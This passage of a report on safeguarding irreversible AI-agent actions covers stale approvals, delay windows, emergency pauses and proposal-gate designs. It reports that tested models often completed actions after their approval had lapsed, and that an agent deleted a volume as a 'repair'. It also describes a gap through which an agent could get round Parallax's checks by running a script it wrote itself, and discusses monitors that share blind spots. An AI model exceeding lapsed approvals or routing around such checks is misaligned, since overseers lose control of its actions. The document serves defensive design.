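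Adding the missing condition isn't always enough if the fact it checks is stored elsewhere. For the file deletion, Zheng and colleagues added a check for other jobs using the file. The check worked if the other job had already registered its use, but failed in all 100 trials in which the job was registering at that moment. It became reliable only when the programs had to take turns. In a similar test of ATR, the refund policy was in a separate record and changed just after the check. The refund went through all 100 times when the final check covered only the order, and never when it covered both records.

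The phone refund could cause this problem too if the clerk issues it on the payment provider's website, because the shop's own order record may not show it for hours and all three checks could pass. The gate should also look up the order with the provider. Even then, the shop can't check its database and pay through the provider in a single step. It can narrow the gap between checking and paying by marking the order "refund in progress" before it pays, as long as the clerk's software blocks refunds on orders with that mark.

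### When the approval itself changes

The manager may also change her mind. If she withdraws her approval in the evening, a check of the order's version will still pass, because no order has changed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that the gate must check, at the moment of commit, that the approval is still valid, covers exactly this action and applies to the current facts.

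The gate should also check that the same approval is both valid and for the current version. Say the manager approves a refund when the order is at version 7, approves it again when the order moves to version 8, and later withdraws the second approval. If the gate checks the two conditions separately, the first approval meets one and the second meets the other. The gate should still refuse the refund, because there is no valid approval for version 8.

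Some existing products have had this problem. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security flaws in three agent products, all since fixed, in which an action went beyond its approval. In five of them, something had changed after the approval. For instance, the agent OpenClaw would run a script that a user had approved even if someone had rewritten it since. Two popular toolkits for building agents, LangChain and OpenHands, also run an approved call without checking whether the approval is still valid.

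Agents don't reliably catch such changes themselves. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact it depended on, changed partway through. The models had instructions to act only while the approval and its conditions still held.

| Model | Unauthorised completions without a notice | Unauthorised completions with a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
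| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The totals for Claude Fable 5 are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. In many of these runs the agent could not have discovered the change, but even when it could have done so by rereading the data, it usually went ahead. Notices are clearly worth sending, especially to stronger models, but the gate still has to enforce the approval because notices can arrive too late. This happened with Qwen, which often sent the final request together with the preparatory one.

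The gate needs a precise record of what the manager approved. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each approval with a digital fingerprint of the action, the evidence the reviewer saw and the version of the company's policy. A separate program holds the password for the action and checks that the fingerprint still matches before using the password. If anyone has altered the refund list since the approval, the fingerprints don't match and the program refuses to proceed.

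Their design checks the approval against the policy in force when the transaction began. If the shop lowers its refund limit overnight, a refund above the new limit could still go out in the morning. The shop may want this for refunds it has already promised, but otherwise it should add the current limit to the conditions.

### Rerun the agent or repair the proposal?

Once the gate has blocked a stale action, somebody has to decide what to do with the agent's work. Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, proposes a strict rule called reject-and-rerun. Agents submit proposals to a central service, which alone can carry them out. Each proposal lists the facts and rules it depends on, and the versions of the model, prompts and tools that produced it. If any of these has changed in a way that affects the task, the service rejects the proposal and the agent has to:

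1. discard the old attempt and any unfinished work based on it;
2. load the current facts, rules and software;
3. start again from a checkpoint that the service recognises;
4. submit the result as a new attempt, with the same label for the intended effect so that the service can't pay the same refund twice.

Changes that don't affect the task don't trigger a rerun. A proposal must pass the service's current checks even if nothing relevant has changed. If the service is unavailable, all proposals wait.

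Salas argues that a proposal based on old rules is no longer what the organisation wants, and that patching it doesn't make it current. In his design, an agent may reuse part of its earlier work only if the service approves that separately. The tests of this design are small, and Salas wrote them himself. In one, a tax rule changed while an agent was checking a new supplier. In all three runs, the system repeated the tax check and kept the legal check, which the change didn't affect. This shows that the rule can work, but the test didn't measure the burden it would place on a busy company.

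Rerunning can take a lot of extra work, as the restarted tasks in the CoAgent tests showed. When Lyu and colleagues instead let each agent repair only the affected steps, the agents used just 15% more text than they would have working one after another. But the repairs depend on the agent's judgement, which was occasionally wrong in those tests. Occasional errors may be acceptable in a draft that someone will check, but not in payments that go out immediately.

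ATR offers a middle way, in which fixed rules decide what to do. Lyu, Ren and colleagues use the example of an agent that proposes an £80 refund for a defective product when its limit is £100:

| What changes before the refund | ATR's response |
|---|---|
| The customer's display name | Updates the name and keeps the refund |
| The limit falls to £90 | Keeps the refund |
| The product turns out not to be defective | Sends the agent back to plan again |
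| The limit falls to £50 | Blocks the refund |
| Another worker issues the refund | Blocks the refund |

In tests, a method that replanned after every change discarded all 84,000 proposals that were still valid, while ATR kept them all and released nothing unsafe. But the 210,000 runs were repeats of just 15 cases, with rules written by the researchers. They show that the software follows its rules, but a shop would still have to write good ones.

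The message an agent gets after a block also affects whether it tries again. Zheng and colleagues looked at cases where no retry could be safe. Models retried 48.2% of the time when the message reported only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate fell to 26.6% with current data, to 5.2% when the message also stated that a condition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the condition. The gate would have stopped the retries anyway, but "a clerk has already refunded this order" is clearly a more useful message than "version conflict".

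In the refund job, ordinary code can often handle the change without the agent rerunning or repairing the batch. The code removes the customer who got her refund by phone, along with her ledger entry and email, and releases the other 199 refunds. The manager doesn't have to approve the batch again, because the total has only gone down and nothing has been added. If the finance team discovers that the overcharge was $6 instead of $8, every amount is wrong and the agent should start again. If the agent changes the amount or payment method of a refund, that refund is a new proposal and needs a new approval, however small the change.

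After a rerun, the reviewer may need to check only what has changed. Suppose the finance team finds 12 more customers affected by the pricing bug, and the agent's new list contains the original 200 refunds unchanged. Bindschaedler and colleagues would let the system reuse an earlier approval if the policy is the same, the relevant details match exactly and the reviewer still has the authority to approve. The system then writes a new approval record that links to the old one. The details it compares must include whether the customer has already had a refund, or the customer could be refunded twice. The manager would then have only 12 refunds to review, though she should also see the new total.

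## How long should an irreversible action wait?

A long wait makes an approved action more likely to be out of date when it runs, but a short one may end before anyone notices a mistake. Companies already offer delays ranging from five seconds to 90 days, and what happens during the wait also varies.

### Delay windows already in use

Gmail's "Undo" button has one of the shortest windows. A user has five seconds to click it after sending an email, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists longer settings of 10, 20 and 30 seconds. Gmail displays "Message sent" straight away, but the University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* explains that Gmail delays the email for those few seconds. Gmail can't recall the email once it has gone.

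Thirty seconds is enough for someone who spots a wrong name just after clicking, but it would hardly help with the refund agent. If the agent sends one email per second, about 170 of the 200 will have gone out by the time it sends the last one. The University of Alaska also warns that desktop and mobile mail programs may not offer the button, so a shop should check whether its agent's emails are delayed at all.

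When someone deletes a file from Google's cloud storage, programs immediately lose access to it. But according to Google Cloud's *Soft delete*, the company keeps the file for seven days by default, and the owner can restore it during that time. The owner can extend the period to as much as 90 days, or set it to zero, which turns the protection off. Soft deletion also covers overwritten files. The owner pays for the storage until the period ends.

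Gmail delays sending an email, while Google Cloud deletes a file immediately but keeps a way to restore it. If a user cancels a delayed email, the recipient never sees it. A soft deletion can break a program that needs the file before anyone restores it. But that failure alerts people while they can still fix the mistake, whereas a wrong email waiting in a queue causes no symptoms. A shop can choose either method for its own data, but it can only use a delay for emails and bank transfers.

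AWS combines both methods for encryption keys, the codes that make scrambled data readable again. Destroying a key usually makes its data permanently unreadable, so AWS waits 7 to 30 days first, with 30 as the default. The key stops working as soon as the wait begins, so programs that depend on it fail while the owner can still cancel the deletion. Customers can also set an alarm that goes off if anyone tries to use the key during the wait.

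This early warning can miss programs that use the main key only to unlock a second key, because they keep running until they need to unlock it again. A shop that opens an encrypted archive once a quarter might get no warning within 30 days. Some keys also come in pairs, with a public half that anyone can use outside AWS to encrypt messages. AWS warns that its alarms can't detect this use, so people could go on encrypting messages that nobody will be able to read. If owners aren't sure about deleting a key, AWS recommends disabling it instead, which has no deadline.

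Blockchain services use delays to protect money. Compound is a lending service run by programs on the Ethereum blockchain, and holders of its COMP token vote on changes to those programs. A proposed change goes through two days of review and three days of voting, and if approved, it spends two days in a timelock, a program that holds changes for a set time. Compound added the review period because people wanted more time to check new code for errors, according to the proposal that introduced it, published on the voting site Tally (2021).

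Braintrust's *Timelock* describes another service with a minimum delay of seven days, which may rise to 14 for major upgrades. Waiting longer makes sense when the stakes are higher, as long as people use the extra time to review the action.

| System | Length of the wait | State during the wait | Way to stop or reverse the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 5 to 30 seconds | The email hasn't left | Click "Undo" |
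| Google's cloud storage | 7 to 90 days, or none | The file is out of use | Restore the file |
| AWS encryption keys | 7 to 30 days | The key exists but doesn't work | Cancel the deletion |
| Compound's timelock | 2 days, after 5 days of review and voting | The change hasn't happened | Cancel the proposal |

An agent with too much access can remove some of these protections. If it sets Google's retention period to zero, its later deletions become permanent, though files it deleted earlier keep their original period. Google Cloud also can't restore files this way after someone deletes the project that contains them. Google recommends restricting who can delete projects, or keeping backups in a different project. An agent that may delete files should therefore not have permission to change the retention period or delete the project.

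### A delay needs someone who is looking

In April 2022, an attacker took over Beanstalk, a cryptocurrency service with a 24-hour waiting period. The attacker submitted a malicious proposal, waited a day, and used a huge short-term loan to buy enough voting power to pass it. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the loss at about $182 million.

According to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*, the attacker had disguised the proposal as a donation to Ukraine. Somebody on the Beanstalk team noticed it during the delay. "We thought it was very strange," a team member said, but they didn't realise that an attack was under way. A longer delay might have helped only if someone had used it to work out what the code would do.

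The person who notices a problem also needs a way to stop it. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2023) reviewed Compound's software for a second blockchain and found that nobody could cancel a change once it was waiting there, even if people could see that it was faulty. Compound's team replied that this was deliberate, because people can cancel the change earlier, on the main blockchain.

Even without a cancel button, a delay can help the people an action affects. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller* describes the wait as a chance for users to leave if they disagree with a decision. Similarly, a shop that plans to delete old customer accounts could warn the customers a week ahead so that they can download their receipts. A delay wouldn't help in this way with the $16,000 refund job, because the customers have no reason to protect the shop from overpaying them.

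### A simple model of the best delay

The following model is an illustration with made-up figures. Suppose the support agent wants to pay a $5,000 refund to a bank card. The model uses five quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the refund is a mistake, here 2%.
- *H* is the harm if a mistaken refund goes out, here $5,000.
- *μ* is the rate at which people detect a mistake. If they need one hour on average, *μ* is 1 per hour.
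- *c* is the cost of each hour of waiting, here $2 for an increasingly annoyed customer.
- *T* is the length of the delay in hours.

If people detect mistakes at random and at a steady rate, the chance that a mistake is still undetected after *T* hours is *e^(−μT)*. The expected loss is then

*L(T) = pH·e^(−μT) + cT*.

The first part is the risk that remains, which falls as the delay gets longer, and the second is the cost of waiting, which rises. The best delay is the point where a little more waiting would cost exactly as much as it saves. At that point the slope of the curve is zero, so *μpH·e^(−μT) = c*. Solving for the delay gives

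T* = (1/μ)·ln(pHμ/c).

Without a delay, the expected loss is 2% of $5,000, or $100. The table shows how far the best delay can reduce it.

| Average time to detect a mistake | Best delay | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 37 minutes | $1 |
| 1 hour | 3.9 hours | $10 |
| 10 hours | 16 hours | $52 |
| 20 hours | 18 hours | $77 |
| 40 hours | 9 hours | $98 |
| 50 hours or more | None | $100 |

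The best delay first lengthens as detection slows, then shortens. When detection takes over 50 hours on average, each hour of waiting costs more than it saves, so the shop might as well pay immediately. Faster detection helps far more than fine-tuning the delay. If detection takes ten hours, no delay brings the loss below $52, but cutting detection to one hour reduces it to about $10.

A delay that is somewhat too long is also cheaper than one that is too short. When detection takes one hour, waiting eight hours instead of 3.9 adds about $6 to the expected loss, while waiting only one hour adds about $29.

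A mistake across the whole refund job would cost the shop $14,400. If the chance of a mistake is again 2%, the expected loss without a delay is $288. Suppose keeping 200 customers waiting costs $20 an hour. With detection in one hour, the best delay is 2.7 hours, and it cuts the expected loss to $73. With detection in ten hours, even the best delay saves only $15, leaving an expected loss of $273, so waiting is barely worthwhile.

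The assumption of steady detection is the weakest part of the model. If the $5,000 refund enters the queue at 5 p.m., when everyone goes home, a 3.9-hour delay ends at about 9 p.m. before anyone has looked at it. The shop has then paid for the wait without reducing the risk. It would do better to count the 3.9 hours in working time, so that the refund goes out at about 1 p.m. the next day. At $2 per hour of delay, the expected loss is then about $42, mostly from the overnight wait, but still less than $100.

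People may never notice some mistakes, however long the wait. If they can detect only half of all mistakes, the best delay for the $5,000 refund falls from 3.9 to 3.2 hours, but the expected loss rises from $10 to $58. The Beanstalk team's problem was more like this one, and the remedy is to give the reviewer better information.

### The value of waiting

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, made a more general version of this argument in 1974. They showed that an irreversible choice can be worth less than it seems when better information will arrive later. Arrow and Fisher wrote about developing natural land. Builders who wait can still flood a valley for a dam next year, but a flooded valley is hard to restore. Building now gives up the chance to learn something and decide differently, and this chance has value even for someone who doesn't mind taking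 risks.

The value of a delay depends on whether new information arrives during it. Suppose a warehouse report tomorrow morning will show for certain whether the shop owes the customer $5,000. Waiting 24 hours costs $48 and removes an expected loss of $100, for an expected net gain of $52. If no report is coming and nobody plans to review the refund, the shop spends $48 and faces the same risk tomorrow.

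The argument also works only if waiting keeps both options open. This is true of the valley and the refund, but an attacker who is copying customer records will keep copying them while the shop decides.

### What happens when time runs out

A delay window needs a rule for what happens if nobody responds before it ends. The software can treat silence as consent, treat it as refusal, or pass the decision to someone else.

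In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (October 2026), Hwang, Choi and Lee had teams of AI agents solve tasks and then propose changes to the team, such as adding a role or rewriting another agent's instructions. In two of the four setups, the other agents reviewed each proposal, and silence counted as consent. A proposal passed this stage once a majority of the agents who took part in the task had commented. Without a majority, it passed anyway 180 seconds after its last edit, and the software recorded the missing comments as non-responses.

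Going ahead after three minutes of silence is more reasonable here than it would be for a money transfer, because later checks follow. At the end of each round, the software either counts the supporting and opposing reviews or lets the team's leading agent decide. The current and changed teams then each attempt the same 20 test problems. The software keeps a backup of the old team and reverses the changes if the new team does clearly worse. A shop that used the 180-second rule for refunds would have no backup, because the money would be gone.

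The rule does restart the clock after every edit, which is worth copying because it stops an agent from submitting a harmless proposal, waiting until the time is nearly up, and then changing it.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a design that refuses by default. An action goes ahead only if every part of the security system that applies to it actively approves, so a missing answer stops it. The design also allows responses between yes and no, such as changing the details of a request, reducing the agent's permissions or deferring the action until a condition holds. Tallam has tested the core of the decision software, but not a full system with live agents.

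A shop can decide what happens to an unreviewed refund by comparing the expected loss from releasing it with the cost of holding it. In the $5,000 example, releasing the refund has an expected loss of $100, while holding it for another day costs $48, so the shop should hold it if someone will look tomorrow. For a single $8 refund with a 2% chance of error, the expected loss is only 16 cents, so the refund can go out if no one responds. In the refund job, though, one mistake affects all 200 refunds, so the shop should set one default for the whole batch, based on its expected loss of $288.

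Escalation, the third option, works when the first reviewer is busy or ill. The second reviewer may be away too, so escalation still needs a final default. If that default is refusal, the customer should get a message that the refund is late.

An approved action should have a latest time as well as an earliest one. On Compound, someone still has to trigger a change after the timelock ends. *Compound v2 proposal execution and timelock*, by cursedid0l, says they have 14 days to do so before the approval expires. A refund approval could similarly expire after two days, so that no one could release a forgotten batch a month later.

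### When waiting does the harm

In late September 2021, an upgrade to Compound introduced a bug that paid some users far too many COMP tokens. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* quotes founder Robert Leshner's warning that there was no control for switching off the payments and that any fix would have to go through the full seven-day process.

Losses had passed $110 million by 3 October, according to CoinMarketCap's *Compound's $150M bug fixed but two day wait remains*, although users had returned enough to reduce them to about $74 million. The fix passed its vote on 7 October, then had to wait another two days in the timelock.

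Blockworks explains that the timelock was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through. But the faulty upgrade had gone through the same process and, according to Compound, passed with broad support. So the timelock did not expose the bug before the upgrade took effect, and it then delayed the repair.

Compound has an exception for emergencies. A small group called the Pause Guardian can immediately switch off certain functions, such as new loans and transfers, but restarting them has to go through the slow route. The group can never stop users from repaying loans or withdrawing their money. This design is sensible because the fast route can only stop things. Reward payments weren't among the functions that Compound lists, so the exception didn't help in 2021.

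Beanstalk's emergency route had the opposite weakness, because it could put a whole proposal into effect after 24 hours. CertiK identifies the function the attacker used as "emergencyCommit". An exception that allows any change is dangerous because an attacker can use it too.

The same distinction helps with agents. Suppose an agent that watches the shop's servers sees one of them sending customer records to an unknown address. Disconnecting the server stops the leak, and someone can reconnect it later, so the agent should be free to do this at once. Deleting the server would also stop the leak, but it would destroy data and evidence, so that should wait. If a server is only failing, the agent could move its work to a spare machine, but wiping the failing server's disk should also wait.

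In the model, a high cost of waiting has the same effect. With an expected harm of $100 and detection in one hour, the best delay is zero once waiting costs $100 an hour or more. Reversible emergency actions also have a lower *H*, which is another reason to let them through quickly. But disconnecting the wrong server could still take the shop offline, so someone who can reverse the action should get a message immediately.

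The shop should list its emergency actions in advance instead of letting the agent decide what is urgent. The PocketOS agent treated deleting a volume as a repair, and an attacker could easily write "urgent" in a support ticket. If the list contains only "disconnect a server" and "stop all payments", a false alarm loses the shop some business but can't send money out.

### Pausing and reversing an agent

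The Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities from an international meeting on AI safety in May 2026. In its companion report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask that human operators be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent be unable to interfere with these controls. They also want the controls to run outside the agent's reasoning, and operators to have milder options than shutting the agent down, such as slowing or isolating it.

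They also say that whoever controls the system in which the agent runs is responsible for stopping the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects. They describe proposals for "undo stacks", which group several actions so that an operator can reverse them together. In the refund job, the operator could reverse the ledger entries as one group instead of searching for 200 separate changes.

The only way to meet this request for irreversible actions is to hold them first. Bengio and colleagues accordingly call for humans to make decisions at set points, chosen according to an action's risk and reversibility. They let the organisation that uses the agent set the thresholds, which seems right because the downside of waiting and the speed of detection vary so much.

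A pause button also needs to stop the delay clock. Suppose the manager notices the $80 refunds and pauses the agent ten minutes before the window ends. If the button stops only the agent, the gate will still release all 200 refunds, because the agent has already finished its part. The button should freeze everything in the queue from that job, and the clock should stay stopped until someone restarts it.

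## What changes when agents write proposals instead of results?

An agent that writes proposals produces text or data, and a separate person or program, with its own credentials, decides whether to act on it. In the refund job, the agent writes the list of refunds, but only the payment program has the password for the payment service.

Like a proposal, an entry in a staging area's outbox describes a payment that hasn't happened. With staging, the agent calls a refund tool and the runtime intercepts the call, so the protection depends on the runtime catching every call. An agent that writes proposals has no refund tool or password. It also has to give its reasons, which an ordinary tool call doesn't include.

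### Drexler's open agencies

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the researcher Eric Drexler developed this separation into a general model for AI safety. He argued for picturing advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform a limited task, rather than as a single agent that both plans and acts. People could then use very capable AI for planning without handing over control, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

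Drexler applied this argument mainly to decisions that leave people time to choose. He expected competition to push people towards letting machines act directly in missile defence and high-speed trading. For long-term strategy, he thought the quality of a decision mattered more than speed. The argument also applies to a batch of refunds, which can wait an afternoon.

In a later essay, Drexler called the arrangement an "open agency". Some models produce many different plans, others criticise and compare them, and task-focused agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a budget and a schedule. These are roles, so one powerful model could in principle fill all of them. The plan has to exist outside the model, where others can read it. Drexler considers a poorly explained plan a good candidate for rejection.

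In a comment, Drexler adds that people need to understand the proposals more than the processes that develop them. This is attractive because nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model reaches a decision. But this approach relies heavily on readers being able to spot a bad plan from its description. Drexler's case is conceptual, and he wrote the 2019 report before today's language models existed. Looking back in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he finds that the abstract model still fits well, although the technology has developed very differently than he expected.

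### Pull requests, drafts and approved plans

Drexler's everyday example is travel planning, where an AI system suggests options and the limited task is to make the reservations. Programmers have long used a similar arrangement called a pull request, a proposed change to a program's code that colleagues can read and discuss before someone merges it into the main version. An email assistant can save a reply as a draft and let the user send it. A coding agent can write a plan and wait for approval before it edits files.

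As with Lemkin's freeze, these arrangements contain an agent only if it can't carry out its own proposal, for example by merging its own pull request. A pull request may also have effects before anyone accepts it, because many projects automatically run tests on the proposed code. If the test system holds a password for a live system, the code can use it, so the tests should run without such passwords.

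### What a usable proposal contains

A proposal such as "Refund the affected customers" is too vague to approve, because the payment program might do something other than what the reviewer intended. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a system that reduces every proposed action to fixed fields: who is acting, the system and object affected, the operation, its exact values, the context, and how far the effects could spread.

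Those fields are enough to apply a rule, but a person judging whether the action is wise needs more. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that propose experiments on recommender systems, the models that select which videos or adverts people see. Each proposal contains a research question, the code to start from, the change to make, and a way to judge the result. If the change replaces a component, the proposal must also identify the old part to remove, because the agent that carries it out might otherwise keep both.

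A proposal for the refund batch could combine these ideas as follows:

| Part | Refund proposal |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Refund $8 to the original card for each of the 200 orders on the attached list, $1,600 in total. Correct the 200 ledger entries. Email each customer once the payment provider confirms the refund. |
| Evidence | The manager's instruction, the dates of the pricing bug, and the price charged and correct price for every order. For order 118, these are $80 and $72. |
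| State it relied on | The order records as of 4:40 p.m. on Monday, with their version numbers. None of the orders had a refund at that time. |
| Expected effect | Each customer receives $8 once. Some refunds may fail because customers have closed their card accounts. |
| Way back | Opposite entries can correct the ledger. The shop can't take back a card refund or an email. |
| Alternatives | Pay ten refunds first and the rest tomorrow, or offer store credit, which the shop can cancel until a customer spends it. |

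The software, not the agent, should fill in the list, the total and the version numbers that let the gate detect a stale proposal.

If the agent reads the wrong column, the proposal may be for an $80 refund on order 118, while the evidence shows a difference of only $8. An ordinary program can catch this by subtracting one price from the other. It has to take both prices from the order records, because an agent that misunderstands the overcharge may write evidence that matches the proposal but is wrong. Listing alternatives in the proposal also helps, because a manager who sees only "approve" and "refuse" may not think of paying ten refunds first.

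### Faramesh's permits

Fatmi's Faramesh, published in January 2026, puts a mandatory gate between an agent's proposal and the tool that carries it out. The gate first converts the proposal to a standard form by discarding the agent's reasoning and justification, putting the fields in a fixed order, and replacing synonyms with standard terms. It then computes a digital fingerprint of the result. In Fatmi's example, requests to "deploy" and to "release" the payments service to production get the same fingerprint.

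The gate's decision is a function

*B(A, P, S)* = permit, defer or deny,

where *A* is the standardised action, *P* is the set of policies and *S* is the current state of the system. "Defer" can mean waiting for a person. The same three inputs always give the same answer, and an error or timeout never counts as permission. If the answer is "permit", the gate signs a permit for that fingerprint, and the tool should refuse to act without one. A permit for an $8 refund therefore can't authorise an $80 refund.

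The state can include budgets, so the shop could enforce its $2,000 daily limit here. The shop would also need to include the order number in each action, because Faramesh carries out an action with a given fingerprint only once. Otherwise, two genuine $8 refunds to the same customer could have the same fingerprint.

Fatmi tested the software on a single workstation with artificial requests. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds. A million copies of one request, spread over 64 parallel workers, never caused a double execution, and all 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly without a permit failed. The reported "coverage" of 99.93% in normal operation is harder to reconcile with these results, because Fatmi defines coverage so that anything below 100% means some actions ran without a valid permit. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test deliberately introduced.

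Fatmi supports the broader claims with argument, comparing Faramesh with logging, checks inside tools and checks in communication protocols by listing the guarantees each can offer, without measuring real products. Fatmi also requires equivalent actions to get the same fingerprint, which is easy for a refund form but much harder for shell commands, where an agent can write the same deletion in many ways. Like Cordon and Atomix, Faramesh doesn't check whether the agent has understood its task.

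### Parallax's separate processes

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, April 2026) separates proposing actions from carrying them out at the level of the operating system. The language model runs in a process that can't read files or run commands, and can use the network only to reach the model provider and a second process called the engine. The agent sends proposed actions to the engine, which checks them and carries out those that pass. OpenSSH, a widely used version of the SSH login program, has a similar division, so that an attacker who takes over the exposed part doesn't gain control of the privileged part.

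The separation fails if someone configures it badly, so at every startup the agent process tests it by trying to write a file, read a known file, open a forbidden connection and reach the engine's process directly. If any attempt succeeds, the program does not start. This check needs few resources, and other systems could easily copy it.

The engine's checks become slower and less predictable as a case gets harder:

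- Fixed rules allow or refuse actions that are clear from their type and target.
- A list of dangerous patterns and a small trained classifier examine the contents.
- A different language model judges unclear cases, up to 100 a day by default.
- A person decides what remains, and silence for five minutes counts as refusal.

Before overwriting or deleting a file, the engine also saves a copy so that the user can restore it.

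Fokou tested the checks by sending 280 harmful tool calls straight to the engine, as if an attacker had taken over the agent completely. Fokou also sent 50 legitimate calls.

| Setting | Harmful calls blocked | Legitimate calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 | 0 of 50 |
| Strictest | 280 of 280 | 18 of 50 |

Few people would tolerate the strictest setting, which blocked over a third of ordinary work. Fokou had improved the rules after early tests exposed gaps, for example by adding 17 patterns for shell attacks, so the final scores, though excellent at the default setting, don't show how Parallax would handle unfamiliar attacks. And even with zero false alarms in 50 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

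The 280 calls tested the engine's checks but did not test whether an agent could break out of its own process. In ordinary runs, three language models refused all the attacks themselves, so the engine made no measurable difference. Fokou reasonably treats the engine as a safeguard in case a model doesn't refuse.

Parallax would be less useful against the refund mistake because it judges each action separately, so each of the 200 refunds of $80 could pass. Fokou relies on other limits to control large numbers of individually legitimate actions. When a command runs a script, the engine checks the command but doesn't read the script, so an agent could write harmful code to a file and then propose to run it.

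### AgentX's auditor

Yang and colleagues use proposals for longer pieces of work. In their AgentX-Model system, an "Assembler" agent studies papers and earlier results, then writes a proposal for an experiment. An "Auditor" agent reviews the proposal in a separate conversation, without sharing the Assembler's context. It checks whether the change, the starting code and the evaluation can together answer the research question. If not, the Assembler revises the proposal or gives up.

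Delivery requires the Auditor's approval and an automated check of the references and code versions. The system delivers only the exact version the Auditor approved, and any later edit needs a new review. A "Model Agent" then writes the code and runs the experiment. People still decide whether a new model goes into use.

In two examples, the Auditor caught flawed plans that had passed the automated check because their references were valid. One draft was supposed to repair biased predictions, but it targeted a different prediction from the one with the problem. The other claimed to combine two earlier models by adding a component from the second to the first, but the Auditor checked the code and found that the first model already had that component. The corrections took about 20 and 27 minutes.

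In a ten-day sample, the system attempted 886 proposals and delivered 262. Yang and colleagues followed up 200 of the delivered proposals, and 177 led to measurements they could verify. The median proposal took 33.6 minutes to produce, which is much less time than an experiment takes but much more than a refund does.

These figures show that a company can run such a review every day, but not how many errors it prevents. Yang and colleagues made no comparison without the Auditor, and the undelivered attempts include those that ran out of time or evidence. They also report that 560 of 636 experiments beat the company's existing models, but many of those experiments started from a version that already did, so this doesn't measure the review's effect either.

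### What the next agent takes as fact

Suppose the shop divides the refund job among five agents, one each to find the affected customers, calculate the amounts, prepare the refunds, correct the ledger and write the emails. If the calculating agent stores $80 in the shared order records, the next three agents have no reason to question it, because it looks just like the prices and dates a person entered.

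If the calculating agent writes a proposal, the $80 stays in a separate document, and the software should withhold it from the next agent until it passes a check. A label such as "proposed amount" gives little protection by itself, since a language model may read the label and use the number anyway. If a wrong figure passes the check, everyone downstream will again treat the error as fact.

Proposals can also reveal problems that no single agent can see. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents with a joint budget of $100,000, where one wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each amount is within the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000. In Sterling's design, the agents send their proposals to a "meta-agent" that sees both, checks them against a fixed list of rules and records the reason for every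 refusal.

Sterling proves mathematically that no agent's proposal, however wrong, can make the design break these rules. The proof doesn't cover badly chosen rules, which the meta-agent would enforce just as strictly. Sterling also recommends further safeguards because real software has bugs. A reader's comment on Drexler's essay *The Open Agency Model* raises the same problem on a larger scale. Even if every part of a system behaves well, the whole can gradually drift toward outcomes nobody wants, as sometimes happens in companies made up of decent people. Rules about totals help with budgets, but a rule against this kind of drift is much harder to write.

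### Five stages and their checks

A simple calculation shows how quickly errors build up. If each of *n* stages introduces an error with probability *e*, and the errors are independent, the chance of a clean job is

*(1 − e)^n*.

With five stages and a 5% error rate, this is 0.95^5, or 77%. Now suppose a check after each stage catches a share *c* of that stage's errors, and the agent corrects whatever the check catches. The chance becomes

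*(1 − e(1 − c))^n*.

If the checks catch four errors in five, each stage lets through only 1%, and 0.99^5 is 95%.

However, a single check at the end would do equally well if it caught four in five of the faulty jobs:

| Checks | Clean jobs |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| After each stage, catching 4 in 5 errors | 95% |
| Only at the end, catching 4 in 5 faulty jobs | 95% |
| Only at the end, catching half of faulty jobs | 89% |

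The case for checking each stage depends on errors being easier to catch early, as they are in the refund job. A check of the calculation can compare $80 with the two prices, while a final check might miss the error because the refunds, ledger and emails all agree. Late checks also waste more work. If the final check caught four in five errors, it would send 18% of jobs back after all five agents had finished.

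These figures assume that the checks never reject good work. The tests of Gecko's judge suggest this is optimistic, but that a four-in-five catch rate is plausible.

### Are the errors and checks independent?

Errors at different stages probably aren't independent, because some jobs are harder than others. This matters less than it might seem. Without any checks, the share of clean jobs would range from 75%, if no two stages ever failed on the same job, to 95%, if all five failed on the same 5% of jobs. Independent errors would give 77%, which is close to the bottom of that range.

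Checking works less well if the checker shares the writer's blind spots. Suppose a developer plants obvious errors in test proposals and finds that the checker catches four in five. In real use, the checker misreads the same column names as the agent and catches only two in five. Each stage then lets an error through 3% of the time instead of 1%, and the share of clean jobs falls from 95% to 86%.

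A second check also helps less if it shares the first one's blind spots. Two independent checks after each stage, each catching four errors in five, would leave 99% of jobs free of errors. If the second check misses exactly the same errors as the first, the figure stays at 95%. Two copies of a model can miss the same mistake without colluding, so this can happen even if, as Drexler argued in 2019, deceptive collusion between AI systems would require unusual and fragile conditions.

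AgentX gives limited evidence on this. The Assembler, Auditor and Model Agent all ran on the same language model, GLM-5.2, yet the Auditor caught the two mistakes described above. A fresh context and a second look at the code can evidently help a model find errors in work produced by the same model. But two selected cases aren't enough to estimate a catch rate or identify mistakes that both agents missed. The Assembler and Auditor also shared a description of the existing model, so an error there could have misled both.

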